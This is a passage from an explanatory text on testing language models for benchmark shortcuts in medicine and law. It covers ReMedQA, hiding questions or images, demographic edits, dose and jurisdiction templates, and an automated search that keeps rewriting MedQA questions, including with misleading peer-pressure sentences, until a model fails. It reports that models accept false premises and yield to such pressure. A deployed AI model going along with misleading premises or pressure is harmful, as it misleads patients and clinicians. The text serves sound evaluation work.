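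Lengthening a wrong option is a cleaner test than lengthening the correct one, because gains from the latter are harder to interpret. Lengthening the correct option fixed 72% of Qwen2.5 1.5B's errors, while lengthening a wrong option spoiled only 40% of its correct answers. The two percentages would be equal if the model ignored the question and picked the longest option in a fixed share of cases. One reason for the difference may be that a model is easier to sway on questions where it was unsure. Another is that the rewriting may have added hints, since GPT-4o received the correct answer along with the options. People checked 100 rewritten questions and found a fault in only one, but they may not notice a hint that helps a language model.

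### Seven versions of the same medical question

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, combined several of these changes in one medical benchmark. It includes 1,259 questions from MedQA, 1,000 from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, and the medical parts of MMLU. Each question comes in seven versions:

- the original;
- the correct option always in position D;
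- no letters in front of the options;
- Roman numerals in place of letters;
- an instruction to select the three incorrect options;
- "None of the provided options" in place of the correct one;
- no options at all.

The last version requires matching each free-text answer to one of the original options. A language model proposed the matches, and people agreed with 95.5% of a sample of 300.

The benchmark has two measures of reliability. For N questions,

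ReAcc = (number of questions answered correctly in all seven versions) / N

ReCon = (number of questions given the same answer in all seven versions, right or wrong) / N

In the "none" version, choosing "none" counts as the same answer as choosing the original correct option. Because ReCon does not measure correctness, a model with high ReCon and low ReAcc would be stable but often wrong.

| Model | Average accuracy across versions | ReCon | ReAcc |
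|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 62.8% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 50.7% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 57.1% | 20.0% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 6.2% | 3.3% |

Whole-set scores always look severe, as with contrast sets. If GPT-5-mini's errors had fallen independently across the seven versions, it would have answered about 31% of questions correctly in all of them, so its actual score of 58% shows considerable stability. Training on medical text didn't reliably help: when three small models were compared with their medically trained counterparts, the medically trained model had a higher ReAcc in one pair and a lower one in the other two.

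Most of GPT-5-mini's shortfall comes from the version with "none" as an option. The model scored 90.6% on the original questions, 64.1% on the "none" version, and above 80% on every other version. Since ReAcc can't exceed the score on the hardest version, the "none" version alone accounts for at least 26 of the 33 points between the original score and the ReAcc of 58.0%. Cocchieri and colleagues removed questions that couldn't work without options, but this doesn't establish that "none" is a valid answer to the rest. They kept almost all of MedQA, whereas the clinician in the earlier test accepted only 68 of 100 altered questions. ReAcc may therefore make models look less reliable than they are, so a tester should report it with and without the "none" version.

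### Hiding the question

A model that can answer without seeing the question must be getting its answer from something else. Researchers developed the test of hiding part of the input for natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* describes two 2018 studies that trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. The classifiers did well above chance on two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, even though the correct answer depends on the premise. The people who wrote the contradictions had often used words such as "not" and "never", and the classifiers learned to associate those words with contradiction.

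In a multiple-choice exam, the equivalent is to show the options and hide the question. Cocchieri and colleagues did this with three of the strongest models they tested. Guessing would give 25%, but GPT-5-mini scored 44.1% on MedQA and 51.8% on the medical parts of MMLU, where Gemini 2.5 Flash also passed 50%. A system that knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 44%.

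Cocchieri and colleagues attribute this to superficial cues in the options, such as shared words or style. The model may also have recalled or inferred the question, as models sometimes did in Nananukul and Kejriwal's reconstruction test. The options-only score shows that the test contains a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the shortcut produced the 90% on the complete questions, because a model that exploits the options when it has nothing else may not do so when it has the full question.

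Hiding the question also directly measures how strongly a model avoids choosing "none". When "none" was the correct option and the question was hidden, GPT-5-mini chose it on only 3.5% of the MedQA items. With no question to reason about, this score mostly reflects the model's prior about exam answers. On the "none" version of the full test, medical reasoning can raise the score only where it outweighs that prior.

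### Removing and swapping medical images

Some medical questions include an image, such as an X-ray, a photograph of a rash or a tissue slide, which a tester can also hide. Gu and colleagues tested six models on questions based on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. Answering correctly without the image isn't necessarily a shortcut, because many of the questions describe the patient in enough detail for a doctor to make the diagnosis.

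For a stricter test, clinicians helped select 175 NEJM questions that no one should be able to answer from the text alone. Some consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, which is the more sensible response even though it counts as wrong.

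Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions to find out where the extra 17.7 points came from. When all four wrong options were unrelated, GPT-5's score rose to 90.9% with the image but fell to 20.0%, the level of guessing, without it. The correct option was still in the list, so a model that had memorised it as the answer to that question should have found it. The result fits a cue in how the options relate to each other, such as a diagnosis that shares features with each of the others. The model could still be relying partly on memory, because it may need the complete original list to recognise a question.

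In the next test, the researchers changed the correct answer to 40 questions by replacing the image with one that matched a wrong option. They left the text alone. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that some of the new images may also be harder to read. Counting the wrong answers that repeat the old correct option would help separate the two explanations.

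These figures are all from the 2025 preprint. Topol (2026), one of the researchers, announced in June 2026 that the stress tests had been published in *Nature Medicine*. The models he names include Claude 3.5, which was not one of the preprint's six, so the journal's figures may differ. His summary is as critical as the preprint's. He writes that the models are "not ready" and use inappropriate shortcuts.

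### Removing words and changing their order

A tester can also hide parts of a sentence. In separate tests on natural language inference questions, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* removed whole classes of words or shuffled the word order, and compared how well eight language models performed. The constructed example below shows two of the removals. Its correct answer is that the hypothesis contradicts the premise.

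| Version | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The committee approved the budget on Monday. | The committee did not approve the budget. |
| Nouns removed | The approved the on. | The did not approve the. |
| Only nouns and verbs | committee approved budget Monday | committee did approve budget |

Removing the nouns hides what the sentences are about but leaves "not", which still suggests a contradiction. Keeping only the nouns and verbs makes the subject clear but removes "not". A model that depends on negation words should therefore perform better without the nouns than with only the nouns and verbs.

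To compare models that start from different scores, the study calculates how much of the performance above chance remains:

R = 100 × (score after the change − chance) / (original score − chance)

On a task with three possible answers, where chance is 33.3%, a model that falls from 90% to 60% has R = 47.

With the nouns removed, the seven models that answered directly kept 36 to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, a similar benchmark whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer simple cues. Shuffling the words widened the gap further for the open models. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on both benchmarks (43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI). One model tested on 400 questions per benchmark is too little evidence to generalize about reasoning models.

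Damaged text also made many models repeat one answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI questions when the nouns were missing, compared with 52% normally. It kept only 22% of its above-chance performance when scored on its raw answers, but 49% after the researchers corrected for its general preference for that answer. Anyone who hides part of a question should check for this, because a model may still be using the remaining text even when its final answers hardly vary.

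MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models could have memorized its questions. To check, the researchers searched the public training data of the OLMo models and compared questions whose premises appeared there with questions whose premises did not. Only seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, and those differences went in both directions. The test could have missed some exposure because the training data came from an earlier OLMo version and the search found only exact matches.

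New questions provided stronger evidence. The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and two language models that were not being tested wrote hypotheses for them. After volunteers checked the answers, 368 questions remained. Of these, 168 imitated MNLI's style, 148 avoided its best-known cues, and the other 52 were made by pairing sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles.

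The models showed the same pattern as on MNLI, even though they could not have memorised these questions. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style questions (50 to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57%). With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept less on the MNLI-style questions (42 to 59%) than on the cue-free ones (62 to 74%). Dependence on words such as "not" can produce this reversal, whereas memorisation can't. The size of the difference is less certain, because a single volunteer checked most of the questions and the cue-free hypotheses were also longer.

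The study concludes that a model's robustness to missing or shuffled words does not by itself prove understanding or memorisation. This robustness came largely from cues in the hypotheses on MNLI, and most likely from knowledge of the subject on the biomedical questions from BioASQ. Using a shortcut doesn't prove a lack of understanding either, since the same models answered 93 to 98% of the cue-free questions correctly when all the words were in place.

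## Building tests for medical questions

A medical question may describe a patient in a dozen details, most of which bear on the answer. Changes that leave the answer the same are therefore harder to find than in school maths. In a maths problem about how long shrimps take to cook, for example, changing the cook's name doesn't affect the answer. Dose calculations are an exception, because a formula gives the correct answer to every variant.

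### A template for kidney function

The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so doctors often lower the dose when a patient's kidneys work slowly. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for women

Weight is in kilograms, creatinine in mg/dL and clearance in mL/min. For a 60-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.0, clearance is 80 × 72 / 72 = 80 mL/min.

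The template below is for an invented drug, so a wrong answer can't come from not knowing the real one.

*A {age}-year-old {man or woman} weighs {w} kg and has a creatinine level of {c} mg/dL. The usual dose of the drug is 200 mg a day, or 100 mg if clearance by the Cockcroft-Gault formula is below 50 mL/min. What are the patient's clearance and daily dose?*

| Patient | Clearance (mL/min) | Daily dose |
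|---|---|---|
| Original: man of 60, 72 kg, creatinine 1.0 | 80 | 200 mg |
| Age becomes 80 | 60 | 200 mg |
| The man becomes a woman | 68 | 200 mg |
| Creatinine becomes 2.0 | 40 | 100 mg |
| Woman of 85, 72 kg, creatinine 1.0 | 47 | 100 mg |
| Man of 85, 54 kg, creatinine 1.0 | 41 | 100 mg |
| Man of 40, 90 kg, creatinine 1.5 | 83 | 200 mg |

Changing only the age to 80 or only the sex doesn't change the dose, but doubling the creatinine level does. The effect of an edit also depends on the rest of the case. With the original weight and creatinine, a man of 85 has a clearance of 55 and gets 200 mg, while a woman of 85 has a clearance of 47 and gets 100 mg. The program therefore has to compute the dose for every variant, because the tester can't label "sex" or "age" as irrelevant to the dose for the whole template.

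The last two rows test for a likely shortcut. A system might lower the dose whenever the creatinine level is raised and ignore everything else. That rule gives the right dose for the original patient and for the one with a level of 2.0, so those cases can't reveal the shortcut. It fails for the small man of 85, who needs the lower dose although his creatinine is normal, and for the heavy man of 40, who doesn't need it although his is raised. The row for the woman of 85 tests for a different error. A system that leaves out the factor of 0.85 would calculate her clearance as 55 and recommend too high a dose.

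The template should keep ages in the adult range, and the program should exclude patients whose clearance is close to 50, because rounding could decide their dose. The question has to name the formula, since doctors use several and another might put the same patient on the other side of the cut-off. If the tester changes the unit of measurement, the number must be converted too (1.0 mg/dL of creatinine is about 88 µmol/L). Asking for the clearance as well as the dose is useful because a guess between two doses is right half the time.

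### Why clinical details are rarely neutral

Most diagnoses have no such formula. Even details that aren't symptoms can make a diagnosis more or less likely. Chest pain suggests a heart attack more strongly at 70 than at 25. Lower abdominal pain in a young woman raises the possibility of a pregnancy outside the womb. Sickle cell disease is more common in people with recent African ancestry, and a fever is more likely to be malaria after a trip to a region where the disease occurs.

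A shift in probability doesn't always change the answer. Bayes' rule shows when it does:

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × strength of the findings

Suppose diagnoses A and B are equally common at the patient's age, and the findings favour A by 50 to 1. The tester makes the patient older, and at that age B is five times as common as A. The odds drop to 10 to 1, so A is still the best answer. If the findings had favoured A by only 3 to 1, the same edit would leave odds of 3 to 5, and B would become the best answer. A clinician who reviews an edited question should therefore check whether the edit could change the best answer. Rejecting edits just because they change a medically relevant detail would rule out nearly all of them.

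Some edits are small enough that they don't change the correct answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) varied each patient's age by up to ten days between repeated runs of the same question. This was safe because none of the patients was a newborn or an infant, for whom ten days can matter a great deal.

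Drug names seem easier to swap, because a brand name and a generic name can refer to the same active ingredient. In 2024, Gallifant and colleagues used pairs of names that physicians had checked to create RABBITS, a set of MedQA and MedMCQA questions with the names swapped. The models of that time lost between 1% and 10% of their performance, and the researchers suggested contamination as a possible cause. However, a brand name can also imply a particular strength, a slow-release form or a combination of drugs, so swapping names can change the question. A model may also do worse because it doesn't know the brand.

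### Adding race and sex to the same case

*Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, September 2026) tested whether demographic details change a model's answer. The researchers put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 MedQA questions. The six phrases described men and women as white, Black or Hispanic. Six models answered every question with each phrase and without any, and the answer changed in 1,097 of the 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

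This figure is weak evidence about the effect of race or sex, because the added phrase often contradicted the question. One variant introduces a 45-year-old white male and then describes a 25-year-old woman with painful double vision. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, changed its answer to this question with four of the six phrases. With one of them, its explanation favoured a tumour over multiple sclerosis. Multiple sclerosis usually begins in young adults, so a reader who thought the patient was 45 might also favour a tumour. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the test a stress test.

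The models also ran at a setting that lets answers vary from run to run, so some answers would have changed without any added phrase. The researchers ran each original question ten times but don't report how often the answers differed. Their figures for individual models range from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM, another medical model, and average 36%, not 20.3%. The figures each correspond to a whole number of questions out of 150, so they may be the share of questions on which at least one phrase changed the answer. But OpenBioLLM's share would then have to be above 80%, because the researchers also report that one phrase alone changed more than 80% of its answers.

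An automated judge, GPT-4o mini, found stereotypes in 3,128 of the explanations. GPT-4o mini was also one of the six tested models, and no clinician reviewed its verdicts.

Replacing the patient's description is better than adding a second one. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, wrote or adapted 415 clinical questions with a slot for the patient, which they filled with labels such as "well-educated (PhD) patient" or "Hispanic unhoused patient". Each model answered each question five times before the label was changed and five times after, and the researchers compared the most common answers. On average, a new label changed the recommendation in 24.0% of questions. This is closer to a worst case than a typical rate, because another model picked whichever label seemed most likely to change the answer.

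Pan and colleagues deliberately left detail out of these cases so that biases would show. But when the findings are weak, a demographic detail can rightly decide the answer, as in the example with odds of 3 to 1. A patient without a home may have nowhere to recover, which can be a good reason for a longer hospital stay. The tester can count a changed recommendation as bias only if a clinician judged in advance that the demographic detail should not affect it.

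### Asking the model to change the case

In the other half of their study, Purkayastha and colleagues had the models write the changes. After a model answered a question, they picked the first option that differed from its answer and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered the rewritten question. The change counted as valid if the model now chose that option and the change was plausible and small.

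One question asks for a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a man who weighs 50 kg. The drug spreads through 60 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight and should reach 0.5 units per mL, so the dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. MedGemma had to edit the question so that the answer became 3,000 units, and it correctly doubled the man's weight to 100 kg. GPT-4o mini had to edit a question about a man with an inflamed bowel so that a different biopsy finding became the most specific one. It changed the man to a woman, which did not change the answer.

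| Model | Accuracy on MedQA questions | Valid changes |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

Overall, 228 of 900 attempts were valid. In 385 of the 672 failures, the change was plausible but didn't alter the answer, and in another 175 the model changed too much. A model that can't find the deciding fact may not have used it to answer the original question, so the test is relevant to detecting shortcuts. But its scores are hard to interpret. Option order alone determined the targets, so some were probably impossible to reach. For example, a heparin target of 30 units, another of the options, would have required the patient to weigh 1 kg. There was also no independent answer key. The model's own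 second answer determined whether the change had worked, and an automated judge assessed whether the change was plausible, so a medically wrong change could pass.

Writing a new case is also a different skill from answering one. A 10% success rate doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1's correct answers came from shortcuts, but the wide differences between models with similar accuracy suggest that accuracy leaves something unmeasured.

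### Plain language and redundant details

Patients and busy doctors don't write like examiners, so *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes question variants that imitate how patients and doctors write while trying to keep the medical content fixed. The benchmark has 92 open-ended questions about lung cancer, based on a US treatment guideline. For each question, an automated system prepared a list of points that an answer should contain and errors it should avoid. Three language models then compare each answer with the list to produce a score from 0 to 1.

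A language model also wrote the variants, under strict rules:

- In the plain-language version, it may replace "recommended" with "advised", or reduced kidney function with "kidneys not great". All clinical facts must stay.
- In the version with redundant details, it may add other illnesses, past medicines or test results that fit the patient. It must not introduce a new contraindication, threshold or qualifier.
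- In both versions, it must not change the core medical entities, the numbers or the qualifiers that determine who a recommendation applies to. An automatic check rejects variants that break this rule.

These rules are sensible, as the kidney template shows. "Kidneys not great" can replace a general mention of reduced function, but not a creatinine level of 2.0, because the reader could no longer work out the dose. Added illnesses are riskier than the balconies in the lease question. Kidney disease, for example, can rule out cisplatin, a common drug for lung cancer. An automatic check may miss this, so a clinician should also read these variants. Chen and colleagues had clinicians review the original questions and the scoring, but describe only automatic checks for the variants.

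They report scores on the variants for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On questions that call for a treatment decision, it scored 0.62 with the original wording and 0.60 with redundant details. Plain language lowered scores moderately, most of all on questions where the guideline gives no clear answer. There are only 17 decision questions and seven without a clear answer, so small differences mean little.

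A third kind of variant, in which the question contains a false premise, had a much larger effect. For example, the question might claim that a patient has already started an unsuitable drug. The score on decision questions dropped to 0.33. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, because accepting a dangerous premise counts as a critical error, and one critical error reduces the score for the whole answer to zero. The model also has to contradict the person asking, which the other variants don't require. The result is a reason for caution about misleading questions, but it isn't comparable with the small effect of redundant details.

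Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested the effects of typing errors, words replaced by others that sound alike, and missing words. The tasks included answering questions about medical notes, judging the sentiment of tweets, and classifying medical abstracts. Performance improved or dropped by less than 5% in 151 of 270 cases, which Joshi describes as notable robustness. The 270 cases appear to be 72 test conditions, each counted once for every performance measure. On questions about medical notes, 37 of 54 cases were stable or better. Performance fell by more than half in 15 of the 270 cases, 12 of them with a GPT model, but none involving questions about medical notes. Removing words reduced performance most overall, though it can also remove the evidence for the answer.

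### A familiar cue against a decisive fact

Adding redundant details to a question leaves the usual answer correct, so Kim and colleagues instead wrote questions in which the usual answer is wrong. Their benchmark, mARC-QA, has 100 multiple-choice questions based on the Einstellung effect, people's tendency to stick with a familiar method when it no longer works.

In one example, a patient takes a drug that prevents blood clots and has symptoms that suggest bleeding in the brain. The text also states that the patient has no brain, so a brain haemorrhage is impossible. Another question concerns a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1's answer was to repeat the measurement on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

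Other questions give a test result near the usual cut-off for treatment but add a fact that means the cut-off doesn't apply to the patient. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to seek more information, which tests whether a model will hold back when the facts don't yet justify a treatment. Three physicians reviewed the questions, and a question stayed in if at least two of them thought a medical graduate could reasonably be expected to answer it.

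Five physicians took the test and averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and o1 with 48%. The physicians' low score could mean that the questions are difficult or that some are faulty, so Kim and colleagues examined the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians missed. The physicians averaged 36% on these and 73% on the rest. Over 15 runs, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of the 20, consistently wrong on eight and inconsistent on three.

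Kim and colleagues argue that faulty questions would have left both the physicians and the model undecided. That is true of ambiguous questions, but a wrong answer key would make good readers look consistently wrong. The eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most physicians missed are therefore the most suspect. The researchers inspected these and found no systematic flaws, though a review by physicians who hadn't written the questions would have been a stronger check. Removing all eight would raise both scores and still leave the physicians at least 11 points ahead, so wrong keys in those questions can't explain the whole gap.

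The benchmark's main weakness as a test for shortcuts is that its questions have no matched originals without the decisive fact. A model that chose a brain haemorrhage in both versions would have ignored the decisive fact, while one that got both wrong in different ways might lack the knowledge or misread the format. Two families of medical models, for example, scored close to zero because their answers went off topic.

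The published scores are for models from around the end of 2024. Kim and colleagues leave newer reasoning models to future work, and the 14-point gap between DeepSeek-R1 and the physicians may no longer exist. The questions are public, so a high score from a 2026 model would also need a check for contamination.

### Automated changes to MedQA

Pan and colleagues' system uses six kinds of change to keep altering a MedQA question until the tested model gets it wrong. *Nature Health* published the study in July 2026, according to *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), where several of the researchers work.

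| Change | Example | Correct answer | Variants that physicians judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None-of-the-others substitution | "None of the options are correct" replaces the correct option | Changes | Assumed to be about 100% |
| Inverted question | The most likely cause becomes "not the most likely" cause | Changes | 96% |
| Impossible value | Creatinine of 4.2 mg/dL becomes 420, with a new option for false information | Changes | 97% |
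| More options | Five options become nine | Stays the same | 86% |
| Irrelevant clause | A cousin's favourite number is 13 | Stays the same | Assumed to be about 100% |
| Pressure towards a wrong option | "Most of your colleagues think" that a wrong option is correct | Stays the same | Not reported for MedQA |

The assumption in the first row is doubtful, since only 68 of 100 such questions passed the clinician's check for Bedi and colleagues.

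The test began with 100 questions that the tested model had answered correctly, so its score could only go down. Another model, o3, then chose a change or combination of changes, looked at the answer and tried again if it was still correct, for up to five rounds. The table gives the share of questions that each model eventually got wrong, which follows from the differences between models that Pan and colleagues report.

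| Model | Failed | Model | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69% | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 94% |
| o3 | 77% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | QwQ-32B | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | DeepSeek-V3 | 98% |
| o3-mini | 87% | MedGemma | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | Gemma 3 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | HuatuoGPT-o1 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | Llama 4 Scout | 100% |

The median after five rounds is 94%. The search stops at the first failure, so a typical change can spoil far fewer than 94% of correct answers. If every round had the same independent chance of success, a 43% chance per round would produce 94% after five rounds, and a 21% chance would produce o4-mini's 69%. The five-round figures don't support MCML's claim that models are "easily confused by the slightest conversational detour", because they combine slight detours with much harsher changes.

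The search also tends to pick out faulty variants. If 4% of variants have a wrong answer key, the chance of meeting at least one in five rounds is about 18%, and a strong model that meets one is likely to be marked wrong for a correct answer. The physicians' checks of single variants therefore understate the effect of bad keys on the final rates.

A change in the instructions may have added to the failures. Before applying any of the six changes, Pan and colleagues replaced "only one option is correct" with a statement that more than one can be correct. This alone lowered median accuracy from 86% to 80%, and the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 by more than 35%. The new instruction can also make an extra answer defensible. In the question with the cousin's favourite number, the correct option is a signalling molecule that makes antibodies switch class, and the number is meant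 to steer the model towards another option, IL-13. But IL-13 also promotes this switching, so a reader allowed to pick several options could reasonably include it.

Inverting the question led to the highest average failure rate, 60%. Pan and colleagues read this as a sign of surface pattern matching, but the inverted question is also harder, because a model has to select every option that isn't the best answer and an incomplete selection counts as wrong. One question asks which options are *not* the most likely cause of a blocked right ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder. DeepSeek-R1 chose three of the four intended options and left out an enlarged prostate. An enlarged prostate can obstruct the flow of urine, so the model may have answered as if the task were to select only impossible causes.

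Pan and colleagues call inverted questions unlikely in practice. They consider misleading pressure and impossible values much more realistic, since doctors sometimes pass on wrong assumptions and mistype test results. However, they describe the pressure sentences inconsistently, calling them highly effective on MedQA in one place and ineffective in another.

The impossible values make a better test because the question includes an instruction to choose the new option if any information is false. Claude Sonnet 4 did not choose it when the creatinine level was 420 mg/dL. A doctor might suspect the wrong unit, since 420 is plausible in µmol/L, but would still have to report the error before answering.

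The researchers also made single changes to 192 open-ended questions from HealthBench, a benchmark written with physicians. They selected a requirement that the model's first answer met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the question to try to make the model miss it. The six strongest models missed the requirement in 76% of cases on average, and the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce. This method avoids the five-round search, but each rewrite still targets one chosen requirement. A harmless rewrite of the same question would show how often a model misses that requirement anyway.

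## Building tests for legal questions

Some statutes set an exact deadline, sum of money or list of conditions, so a program can compute the answer to every variant of a question. Other rules depend on words such as "reasonable", whose meaning no program can compute. Templates therefore work well only for exact rules.

### A template for federal jurisdiction

Most lawsuits in the United States go to state courts, but a federal court can hear an ordinary contract or injury dispute if the parties come from different states and enough money is at stake. Lawyers call this diversity jurisdiction. The U.S. Code's *Diversity of citizenship; amount in controversy; costs*, section 1332 of title 28, requires a dispute between "citizens of different States" over a sum that "exceeds" $75,000, not counting interest and costs, so a claim for exactly $75,000 is too small. A copy of the Code last checked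 for updates on 21 July 2026 has the same limit.

The template needs slots for two names, two states and a sum:

*{A} is a citizen of {state 1}, and {B} is a citizen of {state 2}. {A} sues {B} for breach of contract and claims {x} dollars, not counting interest and costs. Does a federal court have diversity jurisdiction?*

The answer is yes if state 1 ≠ state 2 and x > 75,000. Otherwise it is no.

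| Variant | States | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: Anna Reed sues Omar Haddad | Oregon, Texas | $90,000 | Yes |
| New names: Mei Lin sues Paul Novak | Oregon, Texas | $90,000 | Yes |
| New states, still different | Ohio, Maine | $90,000 | Yes |
| Omar becomes a citizen of Oregon | Oregon, Oregon | $90,000 | No |
| Sum just above the limit | Oregon, Texas | $75,001 | Yes |
| Sum exactly at the limit | Oregon, Texas | $75,000 | No |
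| Sum well below the limit | Oregon, Texas | $60,000 | No |

The wording matters as much as the formula. The template uses "a citizen of Oregon" because "from Oregon" could describe someone who grew up there but has settled in Texas. The question is about diversity jurisdiction, not just whether a federal court can hear the case, because federal courts can hear some claims on other grounds, such as those under federal trademark law, regardless of the sum or where the parties live. A tester who varies the type of claim should exclude divorce, which federal courts leave to the states.

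The mix of variants also needs planning. If the program draws both states at random from the 50, they match in only 2% of the variants, so a system that looks only at the sum will be right at least 98% of the time. In a better mix, the answer is "yes" for half the variants, "no" because of the states alone for a quarter, and "no" because of the sum alone for a quarter. A system that checks only one of the two conditions then scores 75%. Variants that fail both conditions do little to expose these shortcuts, because a system using either one still answers correctly.

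When a case has more than two parties, the template's formula must also include rules from court decisions that are not in the text of the statute. Courts require every plaintiff to come from a different state than every defendant. They let one plaintiff add up several claims against the same defendant, but generally not claims against separate defendants.

### How LegalBench generated its questions

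Guha and colleagues assembled LegalBench from 36 sources, combining existing legal datasets with new ones that lawyers wrote by hand. They sorted its 162 tasks into six kinds of legal reasoning: spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it, reaching a conclusion, interpreting a text and analysing its rhetoric. Six of the tasks test diversity jurisdiction, using questions that a program generated by varying the names, claims and amounts. These tasks range from one plaintiff with one claim against one defendant to two plaintiffs with two claims against each of two defendants. Guha and colleagues doubt that anyone would use a model to answer such questions in practice, but they value the tasks as a test because first-year law students should get every question right.

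The published examples show how easily such a generator can make mistakes. In one from the hardest task, Emma of Kansas and Noah of Delaware sue Elijah and Liam. The facts place Elijah in both South Dakota and New Jersey but don't give Liam's state, probably because the program printed Elijah's name where it should have printed Liam's. The listed answer is yes, but it would be no if Liam were from Kansas. The other example from that task has the same fault, but its answer, no, is still correct because one plaintiff is from the same state as the defendant whose state is given. Checking only the answers would therefore miss the error in that question.

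In the two simplest tasks, the printed "no" examples fail on both conditions. For example, Oliver of Oregon sues William of Oregon for $3,000. A system that checks only the states or only the sum would get that right. Other examples fail on only one condition, such as a claim for more than $6 million in which one plaintiff and the defendant both come from Colorado. None of the printed examples has a total of exactly $75,000.

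### Which facts are legally material

A fact is legally material if changing it can change the outcome under the applicable rule. No kind of fact is material in every question, as with age and sex in the kidney template.

Whether a fact is material depends first on the legal rule. Anna Reed's state of citizenship can affect whether a federal court may hear her dispute with her landlord, but not whether the landlord can end her lease for late rent. Even within one section of the U.S. Code, the material facts change with the type of case. In a class action with at least 100 members, the claims must together exceed $5 million and, subject to some exceptions, only one member and one defendant need to be citizens of different states. Adding "on behalf of 200 other tenants" to a question therefore changes which of the other facts are material.

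Materiality also depends on the jurisdiction, the place or court system whose law applies. Guha and colleagues note that the relevant rule in California may differ from the one in New York. A question about how much notice a landlord must give has no single answer until the tester names the state.

The correct answer can also depend on the date. In 1995 the threshold for diversity jurisdiction was $50,000, so a $60,000 claim that fails today would have met it. Puerto Rico now counts as a state for this purpose, but a historical note in the U.S. Code records the view that a 1940 amendment did not allow a case between a New Yorker and a Puerto Rican. A template should state the jurisdiction and the date, and the tester should recheck the rule before each round of testing.

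### A small edit that changes the outcome

Edits that look like routine background are the most likely to mislead a tester. Suppose Anna Reed, a citizen of Delaware, sues Haddad Foods for $90,000. The company is a Texas corporation (one formed under Texas law) with its headquarters in Dallas. The parties come from different states, so the answer is yes. Now the tester changes "a Texas corporation" to "a Delaware corporation" and nothing else.

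The answer becomes no. Under the U.S. Code, a corporation is a citizen of every state where it is incorporated and of the state where it has its principal place of business. Haddad Foods is now a citizen of both Delaware and Texas, so it shares a state with Anna. If Anna is a citizen of Ohio instead, the same edit does not change the answer, so that version serves as a matched control.

| Anna's state | Haddad Foods is a Texas corporation | Haddad Foods is a Delaware corporation |
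|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Yes | No |
| Ohio | Yes | Yes |

A system that ignores the place of incorporation answers yes in all four cells. One that treats any mention of a Delaware corporation as a warning sign gets the lower right cell wrong.

Some edits that look more important do not change the correct answer. In an example from Guha and colleagues, a company sells most of its goods in Texas, has a factory in Florida, and has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work. The Supreme Court has defined the principal place of business as the place where a company's senior officers direct its activities, so this company's is in California. Moving the factory to Ohio would not change the answer.

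### Invented and altered statutes

A model may know the $75,000 limit from training and answer without reading the rule in the question. The tester can check for this by changing the limit in that rule to "at least $50,000" and telling the model to apply the text even where it differs from real law. A claim for $60,000 then qualifies, and a model that answers no has probably used the real limit. The test works only with sums from $50,000 to $75,000, because both rules give the same answer for any other sum.

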